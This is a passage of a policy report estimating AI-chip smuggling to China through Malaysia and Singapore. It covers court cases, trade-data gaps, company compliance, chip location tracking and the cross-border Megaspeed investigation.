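| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 |

These estimates agree, but they are not independent. Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its model of the Chinese market from CNAS. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) mentions an estimate of over 450,000 chips for the two years, which almost certainly comes from one of these same studies.

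Epoch AI did add a second method, which starts from allegations of diversion outside China. A rough version of the arithmetic goes like this:

1. Indictments and press investigations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents.
2. Some of the chips in the two largest cases may never have reached China. Taking the middle of Epoch AI's range for each of them leaves about 190,000.
3. Epoch AI takes off roughly another fifth for mistaken or exaggerated reports, which leaves about 150,000.
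4. It assumes that investigators and reporters have found around a quarter of all diversion, so it multiplies by four and gets about 600,000.

The full simulation, which draws thousands of random values for each step, gives a median of 530,000. The last step, the detection rate, affects the result most and has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI based it partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The same calculation gives about 190,000 if investigators have found 80% of the diverted chips, and 1.5 million if they have found 10%.

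Epoch AI then averaged the two methods, which raised the median and narrowed the range. The narrower range deserves some scepticism, because averaging reduces error when methods go wrong for different reasons, and these two rely on some of the same press reports. A fair reading is that smugglers very probably moved more than 100,000 chips in 2024 and 2025 combined, and that nobody can rule out a million.

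### What the court cases add

Court cases involve named companies and particular servers, so they can link chips to a hub in a way that market surveys can't. The cases vary widely in how much has been proved.

By far the largest case began in March 2026, when American prosecutors charged people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. They allege that US$2.5 billion of servers went to a company in Southeast Asia that was passing them on to China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) relays reports that the company was OBON, of Bangkok. It adds that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred, which makes it less likely that they stayed there. Prosecutors say specifically that US$510 million worth of the servers reached China, and allege only that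 "most" of the rest did.

Malaysian customs officers have also caught some shipments in transit. In June 2026 they seized 72 server units, declared as computer components and worth RM52.9 million (about US$13 million), at Kuala Lumpur's airport (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another seizure, announced in October, of servers declared as electric components. Both shipments were bound for elsewhere in Asia. The non-profit research group C4ADS (2026) used trade records to trace 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

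The chip counts below are Epoch AI's:

| Case | Route, in outline | Quantity | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro (US) | Southeast Asian buyer, then China | US$2.5 billion, about 80,000 chips | Charged, March 2026 |
| Megaspeed | Data centres in Malaysia | Up to 50,000 chips | Alleged; the company denies smuggling |
| Aperia and Li Ming (Singapore) | Singapore buyers; final destination not public | US$390 million, about 15,600 chips | Charged with fraud; no verdict |
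| ALX Solutions (US) | Freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia | About 1,600 chips | Charged, August 2025 |
| Hao Global (US) | From the United States | 1,776 chips | Admitted in a plea deal |
| Airport seizure (Malaysia) | Through Malaysia to elsewhere in Asia | 72 server units, about US$13 million | Seized, June 2026 |
| Second seizure (Malaysia) | Through Malaysia to elsewhere in Asia | US$12.2 million | Announced October 2026 |
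| C4ADS trade records | Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China | US$13.4 million | Traced by researchers |

About 95% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations comes from cases with a link to Southeast Asia. This is the best evidence in Washington's favour, since it suggests that the hubs are the main route. But two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up nearly all of that computing power. American investigators and reporters have also looked hardest at this region, so they may have missed other routes.

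The Megaspeed figure is especially doubtful. Nvidia's auditors found 86,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had imported, and Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all the others. If Nvidia is right, the total across all allegations falls from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000.

Epoch AI attributes only one quantity to a guilty plea, Hao Global's 1,776 chips, which is well under 1% of Epoch AI's total. The plea refutes Huang's earlier claim that there was no evidence of smuggling, but it doesn't show how much smuggling there is. Grunewald reports that two unnamed people who know a former Megaspeed executive told *The Information* that she had helped arrange the shipment of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would be about half of Epoch AI's central estimate for all smugglers combined, but no court has tested the claim.

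### Chips that Chinese companies rent

None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese companies use without taking delivery of them. Teoh cites an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. An H100 draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the rest of the server, so that half, 700 megawatts, could run at most about 540,000 H100s. The true number must be well below that, because much of the capacity runs ordinary websites and business software. Even so, there could be about as many rented chips in Malaysia alone as smuggled chips in total.

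In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centres, and planned to take the finished models home. Fortune (2025) reported that Malaysia's trade ministry was checking the story. This kind of business broke no Malaysian law, and until November 2026 it was mostly legal under American law too. Malaysia's permit rule for chips leaving the country would not have applied, because no chip had crossed a border.

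The chips that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries bought without a licence before BIS's guidance of May 2026 are harder to classify. Tolomia cites an anonymous source who puts their number in the hundreds of thousands. BIS considers such sales illegal, but the chips may still be in the Malaysian data centres to which the sellers delivered them. Calling them smuggled would be misleading, because the local authorities could find them all at the locations listed in the paperwork.

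People in Washington often don't distinguish between smuggled and rented chips. Grunewald estimates that the two together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. That total is reasonable for judging how strong Chinese AI companies are, but it is a poor measure of how badly Malaysia polices its ports, because better customs work would not affect the rented part.

### What trade statistics can show

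Every international shipment should appear in both the exporting and the importing country's customs records, so a mismatch may mean that someone lied. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded US$3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only US$0.6 billion of exports.

The direction of the gap is consistent with smuggling. Selling restricted Nvidia chips is legal in China, so importers there have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs, while exporters have a strong reason to hide them from Malaysian customs. The missing US$3.2 billion would buy around 100,000 chips at the Super Micro case's average of about US$31,000 each, which is a bit over a fifth of Epoch AI's central estimate for those two years.

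At least part of the discrepancy has innocent explanations. Customs services usually record imports by country of origin and exports by declared destination. If a factory in Johor sells a server to a trader in Singapore, who sells it on to Shenzhen, China records an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Johor's large server factories include a Super Micro plant that can produce up to 5,000 racks a month and a nearby site where the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has assembled racks since 2023, according to TrendForce (2025). Many servers also contain no restricted chips, and the customs code does not distinguish those that do. Juniewicz's title describes the data as "consistent with" smuggling, which is about as strong a claim as the evidence allows.

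Import surges are even weaker evidence. Taiwan exported US$1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up 366% from a year earlier, and Tom's Hardware questioned whether Malaysia was building data centres or serving as a conduit. Malaysia was certainly building data centres, and buyers had reason to hurry because the Diffusion Rule was due to take effect that May.

According to Notebookcheck, Malaysia imported US$6.45 billion of graphics processors, the category that includes AI chips, in the first four months of 2025. That was 32% more than in all of 2024, which implies about US$4.9 billion for that year. The missing US$3.2 billion is therefore about 28% of Malaysia's imports over those 16 months, and a smaller share of the full two years. On these figures, most of the processors that entered Malaysia did not go on to China, although the customs categories do not match exactly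 and shipments that smugglers falsely described at both ends would not appear in the data.

Licensed sales will make the Chinese data harder to interpret from 2026 on, because an analyst who finds a jump in Chinese server imports will have to work out how much of it Washington allowed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but that the records mark them as approved, not shipped. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing decided whether to let them in. Grunewald thinks that only about 40,000 have entered the mainland under the new policy.

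### Records that would settle the argument

Washington and the hubs could resolve much of the dispute with a subtraction for each large buyer:

missing chips = chips delivered − chips lawfully moved elsewhere − chips found on site

Nobody holds all three numbers, though sellers know what they delivered. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott asked for a full account of Nvidia's revenue from Southeast Asia and the chips it had sold or shipped there, and IANS reports that Huang agreed to provide it. The account will help less than Scott may expect, because Nvidia sells many chips to server makers, and its shipping records may end at a factory in Taiwan. The committee would also need the same records from Dell, Super Micro and their competitors.

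Host governments would have to supply the second number. Malaysia has export permits and customs declarations, but no import licence to match them against. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes digital waybills and mandatory reports to BIS from logistics companies. These measures would make a shipment easier to track after it leaves the first port.

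Estimating the third number requires counting chips, and BIS could help by choosing some of the sites it visits at random. If it visited 300 randomly chosen deliveries and found every chip, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of deliveries had chips missing, and researchers would no longer have to borrow a detection rate from tax evasion. It would also need to visit all the biggest buyers, since one or two of them could account for most of the diversion. Software that reports a chip's location could replace some of the visits, and Tavenner writes that American policymakers increasingly favour the idea.

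Even an exact count of the chips would not show who is using them. Data-centre operators would also have to disclose their large customers and those customers' parent companies, which Malaysian law does not require. Even if the US and Malaysian governments agreed on how many chips are in Johor, they could still disagree about whether a Chinese company should be allowed to rent them.

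## Whether company compliance can replace state enforcement

Nvidia and its resellers are already deciding who can rent chips in Johor through the terms they set for data centres, while governments may take years to agree on the question. Governments that don't enforce US rules rely on companies to apply them. Singapore expects companies to take foreign controls into account, and Malaysia's trade minister has told data centres to comply with the November rule. This approach works fairly well with companies that plan to buy more chips next year but badly with the rest, and even careful companies comply largely because they fear the US government.

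### Why companies obey a rule that no local officer enforces

A Malaysian data-centre operator with no American customers still has good reason to follow American rules, because BIS can cut off its chip supply by adding it to the Entity List. Demand for Nvidia's chips exceeds supply, so a company that loses its place in the queue cannot easily buy elsewhere.

Nvidia can also cut off a buyer on its own, as it did with Megaspeed. In late 2026 it reportedly used that power to set terms for "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI computing power. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that partners had to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. The limit applied only to new contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff passed it on verbally. Teoh adds that partners must give Nvidia some information about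 their customers.

By the end of November, Nvidia was requiring neoclouds to list their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocated any chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this to *The Information* and adds that Nvidia can take chips back if the data centre meant to house them is late. That term is probably meant to keep scarce chips in use, but it could also catch a buyer whose data centre does not exist. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the 49% cap to reporters, and declined to comment on the customer lists.

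Lenders react even faster than suppliers. An executive at a Malaysian investment bank told Teoh that once the United States starts investigating a company, "no lender will touch you". Other bankers said on 13 November, three days before BIS filed its new rule, that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled, and they expected delays of up to six months. In the same week YTL Power, whose group is an Nvidia cloud partner, lost an eighth of its market value (RM5.5 billion) as investors tried to work out how much of its business depended on Megaspeed. This pressure is quick but also rather unfair, because banks and shareholders do not wait for proof.

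### Turning away lawful customers

Companies that fear a penalty often refuse business that the law allows, which researchers call over-compliance. In a hypothetical case, an operator would earn US$5 million from a lawful contract with a Chinese company, but losing its chip supply would cost it US$300 million. Refusing is the better choice if accepting the contract carries more than about a 1.7% chance of that loss (5 ÷ 300). A lawyer can rarely promise that the risk is smaller, especially when the rule is only a few weeks old. BIS does not punish companies for turning away permitted customers, so uncertainty about the rule gives them a reason to refuse.

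Some chip sellers already behave this way. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays a CNBC report, based on two unnamed people, that sellers now refuse to supply a neocloud if any of the computing power will go to Chinese companies. The law is much more permissive. A data centre in Japan with 10,000 H100s would face these limits, if its sales are in proportion to its chips:

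| Limit | H100s that Chinese customers may rent |
|---|---|
| US rule of November 2026 | 757 without a licence, more with one |
| Nvidia's reported cap | 4,900 |
| Some sellers' reported condition | None |

Nvidia sets its cap as a share of business, whereas BIS measures processing power. Nvidia's cap is therefore looser than US law for a large data centre and stricter for one with fewer than about 1,550 H100s. A company that followed only Nvidia's cap could break US law.

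The economists Matthieu Crozet and Julian Hinz measured a similar effect in *Friendly Fire* (2020), a study of the sanctions that Russia and 37 countries, including the United States and Japan, imposed on each other from 2014. They estimated what the 37 countries would have sold to Russia without the dispute, using a gravity model, which predicts trade between countries from factors such as their size and distance. Most of the exports those countries lost were products that Russia's embargo, mainly on food, did not cover.

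Crozet and Hinz then looked for the cause in the customs records of individual French exporters. Difficulty in getting banks to finance the trade played an important part in the fall in these other products. Consumer boycotts and a general sense that Russia had become risky did not explain it. The result does not measure over-compliance alone, because Western law did restrict some goods and some dealings with Russian banks.

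The finding that a few gatekeepers can stop much more trade than the law forbids should carry over to chips. The effect may even be stronger there, because an exporter can switch banks more easily than a data centre can replace Nvidia. But the study offers little evidence on whether companies can replace the state. French exporters and banks were obeying their own government's sanctions, which French officials enforced, while a neocloud in Johor faces no such officials. Export records also show the trade that honest firms gave up but are a poor guide to what dishonest firms hid, and company checks would mainly have to stop smuggling.

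### The buyers that company checks miss

Suppliers' threats, like BIS's penalties, are weak against a shell company, which has no reputation or future orders to lose. The reward for setting one up can be large. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, put the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia B300 chips at US$2.8 million.

An established reputation does not guarantee that a company will be honest. Super Micro depends on Nvidia as much as any neocloud does, yet American prosecutors have charged one of its co-founders in a case involving US$2.5 billion of servers. If the charges are true, the people involved thought the sales were worth the risk to an established company.

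The supply chain is also too long for any one seller to see all of it. Nvidia may sell chips to a server maker, which sells servers to a distributor, which sells them to a neocloud, which rents them to a tenant with customers of its own. If the neocloud provides an honest customer list, Nvidia can identify the tenant, but not who is using the tenant's account or who will buy the servers second-hand.

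Over-compliance can make this problem worse. Stan reports that thousands of B300s have gone up for sale since the November rule took effect, many of them originally meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Asian data centres are seeking American customers, so many of these chips may be used lawfully. But each resale adds a buyer that Nvidia did not choose, and some of those buyers will be easier to deceive than Nvidia.

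Sellers have a financial reason not to investigate buyers closely, since asking an awkward question may lose them the sale. Morrison Foerster point out that the worldwide data-centre control depends on what a seller knows at the time of the transaction. Ignoring an obvious warning sign is no defence, but a seller can still avoid looking for less obvious ones.

*The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) argues that Nvidia grew by selling to everyone without needing to know where its chips ended up. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said that buyers "monitor themselves very carefully". On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, and that there were "sources of leakages" along the supply chain.

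Nvidia's position changed as pressure from Washington grew. The reports of the 49% cap and the customer lists, and the sellers' complete ban on Chinese tenants, all date from November 2026, the month of the new rule. Some of this timing may only reflect when reporters found out. Still, it suggests that company compliance depends on government enforcement, in this case by the US, and so can hardly replace it. If BIS lost interest, the terms could loosen as quietly as they tightened, since Nvidia apparently never wrote the 49% cap down.

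### What an advisory adds

A government can strengthen these incentives with little effort by telling companies about foreign rules, as Singapore did in its April 2025 circular. Companies that have been warned will find it harder to plead ignorance to BIS or a Singapore court. The warning also helps a compliance manager justify to the sales department why the company should refuse a lucrative order.

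An advisory does not provide inspectors to count servers or check a buyer's answers. It is most useful to companies that would comply if they understood the rule. Smugglers already understand the rule, because it is why Chinese buyers pay extra.

Company checks are more useful when a state is willing to act on them. Singapore's fraud cases rest on the questions manufacturers asked about who would use their servers. Without such questions, there may be no lie to prosecute, and a buyer who does lie risks little if the police never follow up.

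### Checking where a chip is

Technology could remove some of the need to trust buyers. In a ping-based location check, a server at a known place sends a message to a chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the reply time sets a limit on the distance:

greatest possible distance in km = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

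If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot speed it up. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key so that another machine can't answer for it.

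A remote location check cannot show whether a chip that doesn't reply is offline in Shenzhen or broken in Johor. Somebody has to visit the site to find out.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, compares ping-based location checks with alternatives including video inspections and inventory software. It rates ping-based checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, as the most robust option. It describes the cost as feasible though not trivial, and predicts that the checks would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that the debate has largely neglected.

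CSET recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS settles on any. One body should track each chip's intended location, even after several resales. An independent organisation should run the servers, because a chip company checking its own customers has a conflict of interest.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool and would continue its own visits to customers. The tool covers just over 100,000 data-centre chips, far fewer than the 879,000 that BIS approved for China alone in about six months. The requirement also applies only to neoclouds, so it would not cover a trader who claims to be buying servers for its own office.

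Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, was one of three chip bills cleared on 3 December to join the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the defence bill's text, released on 8 December, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. At that point the House could vote on the bill within days, but it was not yet law.

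How much the requirement achieves will depend on details that an earlier draft left open. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, examines the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips and let it choose among several kinds. One was a "periodic" audit, and Rehman fairly objects that an operator who knows the date can move the evidence first. A company attestation, another option according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), would amount to one more signed promise from a buyer.

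Chip suppliers have opposed the bill's tracking requirements. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account alone is not conclusive. Nvidia's decision two weeks later to make its own tool compulsory for some customers supports his account, although software that a customer runs is easier to build than a check that can withstand a determined smuggler.

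Host governments have different grounds for objecting. A tracking network would show American officials where Malaysia's computing sites are, perhaps including some that serve its ministries and banks, and Washington would decide which locations were not allowed. Under the CSET proposal, an independent organisation would run the servers, but BIS would certify it. Some buyers might also prefer Huawei's chips to ones that a foreign government can track. Beijing has already called the plan to add the three chip bills to the defence bill a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

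Malaysia's objections might weaken if it received the data too. Its trade minister has asked Washington for a list of chip importers because his government does not have one. If Malaysian customs officers learned that 40 servers in Johor had stopped replying, they could check them against the export permits on file and visit the building the same day. If the alert went only to BIS, it would have to ask Malaysia for permission to inspect the site.

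## What the Megaspeed investigation shows about cooperation

The United States, Singapore and Malaysia have all investigated what happened to AI servers linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips. No single country holds all the evidence, because an American supplier has sales records, Singapore has the customs declarations, and the servers went to Malaysia. Cooperation gave American agents access to Megaspeed in June 2025, but neither the United States nor Singapore has disclosed that the cooperation produced evidence for a trial.

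The case became famous because some American officials reportedly suspected Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, of spying for China. Reuters could not verify the spying allegations, and Beijing rejects them.

### Two official accounts

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs published the country's account in a statement on 12 November 2026. The US Department of Justice published the US account four days later in *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026). The Malaysian entries in the table below come from ministers and the trade ministry, MITI.

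| Date | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an inquiry into Megaspeed | Washington |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs open their own inquiry into several companies, including Megaspeed | Singapore |
| April 2025 | Malaysian police start looking into US claims that diverted chips pass through Malaysia | Malaysia |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Washington |
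| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Washington |
| 24 June 2025 | BIS agents carry out a check at Megaspeed, and Singapore police interview Alice Huang and take her passport | Both, with differences |
| 7 July 2025 | Singapore asks US authorities for help with the server maker Super Micro | Singapore |
| From September 2025 | Singapore repeats the request to the Justice Department and the FBI | Singapore |
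| February 2026 | Singapore finds insufficient evidence against Huang over the declarations, warns her for misleading the police and bars her from returning | Singapore |
| 13 November 2026 | MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed and is checking for re-exports | Malaysia |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS files a rule that puts Megaspeed and six other firms on the Entity List | Washington |

The two governments hardly contradict each other, but each leaves out what the other complains about or takes credit for. Both had reasons to present themselves well. Singapore was trying to avoid a reputation as a smuggling hub, and the Commerce Department was responding to reports that it had failed to move the case forward.

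Washington's inquiry had begun by the end of 2024, but Singapore says it learned of American interest in Megaspeed only on 24 June 2025. By that account, both countries investigated the company for about four months before Singapore knew of the American inquiry. Washington may have had good reason to keep quiet, since a leak would have given Megaspeed time to move servers or destroy emails. But Singapore's police, unlike American agents, could search offices and compel answers in Singapore.

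### The check of 24 June 2025

BIS needs the host country's permission to check exported goods, so someone in Singapore's government presumably heard about the visit shortly before it took place. That is consistent with the ministry's account if Singapore found out through the arrangements for the visit.

The governments describe the visit differently. The US Department of Justice says BIS agents acted "in conjunction with" Singaporean law enforcement officials, and later calls the visit an "enforcement action". The Ministry of Home Affairs calls it a "voluntary" post-shipment verification by BIS. It mentions its own police only to say that they interviewed Huang the same day, in a separate inquiry. The timing suggests some coordination, because the police needed to know that Huang, who did not live in Singapore, would be there.

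"Voluntary" is the more accurate description under Singapore law, because BIS agents cannot compel anyone there to cooperate. The company still has a strong incentive to agree. If BIS cannot verify a buyer, it can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes further purchases harder. A refusal may also count as a reason for harsher measures.

The check also could not establish where the servers were. The ministry said they had passed through Singapore to Malaysia "without entering the Singapore market". Neither government has published what the agents found.

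American agents and Singapore police both interviewed Huang. Comparing her answers would have been an easy and useful way to cooperate, especially since the police later concluded that she had knowingly given them some inaccurate information. Neither government has disclosed whether this happened.

### The dispute over Super Micro

Two weeks after the check, on 7 July, Singapore's police and prosecutors told US authorities that the American company Super Micro was giving them "limited cooperation", and asked for help in getting more. The ministry says they repeated the request several times from September, but that by November 2026 Singapore had still received only "limited information or assistance" about the company.

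The joint American statement mentions neither Super Micro nor the requests, and no public American answer had emerged by early December. When a moderator asked Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, about it on 16 November, she declined to speculate about the Justice Department or the FBI. AsiaOne quotes her as saying that law enforcement agencies "often have reasons" for providing or withholding information. She had also met the US deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau, and they agreed to keep lines of communication open.

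Super Micro said that Megaspeed was "never" its customer and disputed the charge of limited cooperation, according to *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang’s friend* (Gerut, 2026). Even if Megaspeed was never a direct customer, it could have obtained Super Micro servers through a distributor or another buyer. Singapore's ministry called Super Micro's information relevant to the inquiry, which covers several companies, but did not say that the firm had sold directly to Megaspeed.

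The server maker's records could still help. They normally include each server's serial number, first buyer, delivery address and any end-user statement the buyer signed, and they may show where a customer later asked for a repair. If a customer had requested a new part in Shenzhen for a server declared for Malaysia, that request would be much better evidence of where the server went than any paperwork held in Singapore.

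The company has presented itself as more helpful in Taiwan. In July 2026 it said it was cooperating with a Taiwanese investigation into the diversion of AI servers, but denied that the authorities had raided its office, according to Focus Taiwan's *Supermicro says Taiwan office not raided, cooperating with export probe* (2026). Taiwanese prosecutors can search the company's local office, which gives it a reason to answer them, whereas detectives in Singapore cannot, without American help, compel it to hand over records it keeps in California.

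### Mutual legal assistance

Police forces share a lot of information informally, through liaison officers and meetings like the one on 7 July. This is quick, but it depends on goodwill, and the material may not be in a form that a court accepts. Mutual legal assistance is the formal alternative, in which one state asks another to use its own legal powers to collect evidence. For Super Micro's records, it would work roughly like this:

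1. Singapore's police set out the suspected offence, the records they want and why the records matter.
2. The Attorney-General's Chambers, which handles such requests for Singapore, sends this to the US Justice Department.
3. The department checks the request against American law and priorities. If it agrees, it asks a federal court for an order.
4. Super Micro has to produce the records or challenge the order.
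5. The department sends certified copies to Singapore, which normally may use them only for the case it named.

Singapore and the United States have long had only a narrow legal assistance treaty, covering drug trafficking. They can still help each other in other cases, because Singapore's law allows assistance to any country that promises the same in return, and an American statute lets federal judges act on foreign requests without a treaty. But without a broader treaty, neither country has a general duty to help.

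The ministry describes a request at a meeting and several reminders, which may or may not have been formal requests under this procedure. If they were informal, the Justice Department had nothing to take to a judge, and Singapore's complaint is partly about help it had not formally requested. If Singapore sent a formal request in 2025 and got little back, the American record looks considerably worse. Singapore could clear this up by publishing the date of any formal request, without revealing its contents.

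Even a formal request might have come too late. A panel that President Obama appointed reported in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for online records. At that speed, the answer to a request sent on 7 July 2025 would have arrived in May 2026, three months after Singapore's police made their decision about Huang.

### What Singapore decided about Alice Huang

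In February 2026 the police, after consulting prosecutors, concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Huang had committed an offence over possible false declarations about the servers. This conclusion did not clear her, let alone establish that the declarations were true.

*Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) reports that the authorities cited the limited information they had received from the United States and other jurisdictions. The ministry's own text is more careful, describing the unanswered requests in one paragraph and the lack of evidence in the next without explicitly connecting them.

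The connection is plausible but incomplete. To prove a false declaration, the police needed to show that the servers left Malaysia and that Huang knew they would. Super Micro's files might have shown who ordered the servers and what the buyer promised, but probably not that the servers left a data centre in Johor a few months later. To show that, Singapore needed records from Malaysia or from wherever the servers ended up.

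The police concluded that Huang had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. Her formal titles may have made her role easier to play down. Koh reports that she was a director only from March to November 2023, but the American statement describes her as chief executive in June 2025. Megaspeed says she officially left on 30 August 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

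She received a "stern warning" for misleading the police, and the allegation has not gone to trial. Singapore's High Court held in 2015 that such a warning expresses only the authorities' opinion that someone has committed an offence, and is not a finding of guilt.

The various claims in the case have reached very different stages:

| Claim | Response | Official result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
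| Megaspeed diverted chips | Megaspeed says its business is lawful | No charges reported; investigations continue |
| Huang was involved in false declarations | Reuters could not reach her | Insufficient evidence, according to Singapore's police |
| Huang misled the police about her role | Reuters could not reach her | A warning and a re-entry ban, without a trial |
| Super Micro gave Singapore little cooperation | Super Micro disputes this | None |
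| Chips linked to Megaspeed left Malaysia | Malaysia's prime minister saw no indication of it | Customs checks announced; no result published |

### One set of facts, three sets of offences

States usually help with compulsory measures, such as searches, only if the conduct would be a crime in both countries, a condition called dual criminality. The names of the offences need not match, because officials compare what the suspect allegedly did. Lying to a supplier or a customs service about where goods are going can be an offence in both the United States and Singapore, so dual criminality should not have stopped the United States from helping. US law also requires dual criminality mainly for search warrants, and is less strict about ordinary orders to produce documents.

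American requests to Asia are harder, because much of what BIS forbids is legal there. No authority has established what happened to the servers, but four possible histories show the difficulty:

| Possible history | United States | Singapore | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The servers went on to China | Re-export without a licence | An offence if somebody lied about the destination | An offence if the papers were false, or if they left without a permit after 14 July 2025 |
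| Megaspeed passed them to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Johor | In-country transfer without a licence | An offence if somebody lied about the end user | None apparent |
| A Chinese company secretly controlled Megaspeed | Sale without a licence, from November 2023 | An offence if somebody lied about the owner | None apparent |
| Megaspeed kept the servers and rented them to Chinese customers | Mostly lawful before November 2026 | An offence only if somebody lied about this to get them | None apparent |

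Press reports point to more than one of these. According to Tan, *The New York Times* reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre for the Chinese technology company Alibaba. If that is all that happened, the chips never left Malaysia, and American prosecutors would struggle to get a Malaysian court to order the data centre to hand over its customer records. Malaysia has a general assistance treaty with the United States, but Malaysian law on such requests normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries (dual criminality). The data centre could hand over the records voluntarily if its contract with the tenant allowed it.

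Investigators in Taiwan have the same trouble, because prosecutors there have to find an offence that fits the conduct. Taiwan does require permits for controlled goods and for buyers on its own list, so Zafar (2026) is too sweeping in writing, in *Super Micro Insists Cooperation as Taiwan Authorities Storm Offices*, that re-exporting chips to China is not a crime under Taiwanese law.

Singapore and Malaysia should find it easier to help each other, because both punish false customs declarations and both belong to a Southeast Asian treaty on mutual legal assistance. The ministry says Singapore sought information from "other destination jurisdictions", which presumably included Malaysia, but it criticized only the American side. It did not disclose what Malaysia sent.

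### What Malaysia could have added

Only Malaysian officials had the legal power to enter the data centres and check the racks against the paperwork. MITI said on 13 November that it had made verification visits to centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant. But the ministry described the visits as "part of its regular monitoring of the data centre sector" and said they did not mean that it had cleared any company (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*).

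AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reports that MITI warned companies against misrepresenting their dealings with government agencies. MITI was evidently annoyed by the suggestion that it had cleared the two companies. The episode shows how easily a company can present a routine official visit as an endorsement, particularly when investigators in other countries don't know what the officials looked at.

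A count would have been hard to interpret anyway, because Speedmatrix brought in its own servers and the officials had no import licences to check them against. Nvidia and the server makers had delivery figures, and Commerce had asked Nvidia for its records in May 2025. If Commerce had given Malaysia a list of serial numbers that summer, a few inspectors could have checked the racks in days. Neither government has said it did. Malaysia's trade minister was still asking Washington for the names of chip importers on 1 December 2026, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

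AsiaOne's *A secret transit hub for Nvidia AI chips?* (2026) reports the home minister's description of a Malaysian police inquiry in April 2025. That makes three national inquiries into overlapping events within about 16 months. On 13 November, MITI promised to work with Singapore and the United States while making independent checks, but it did not mention formally asking either country for evidence.

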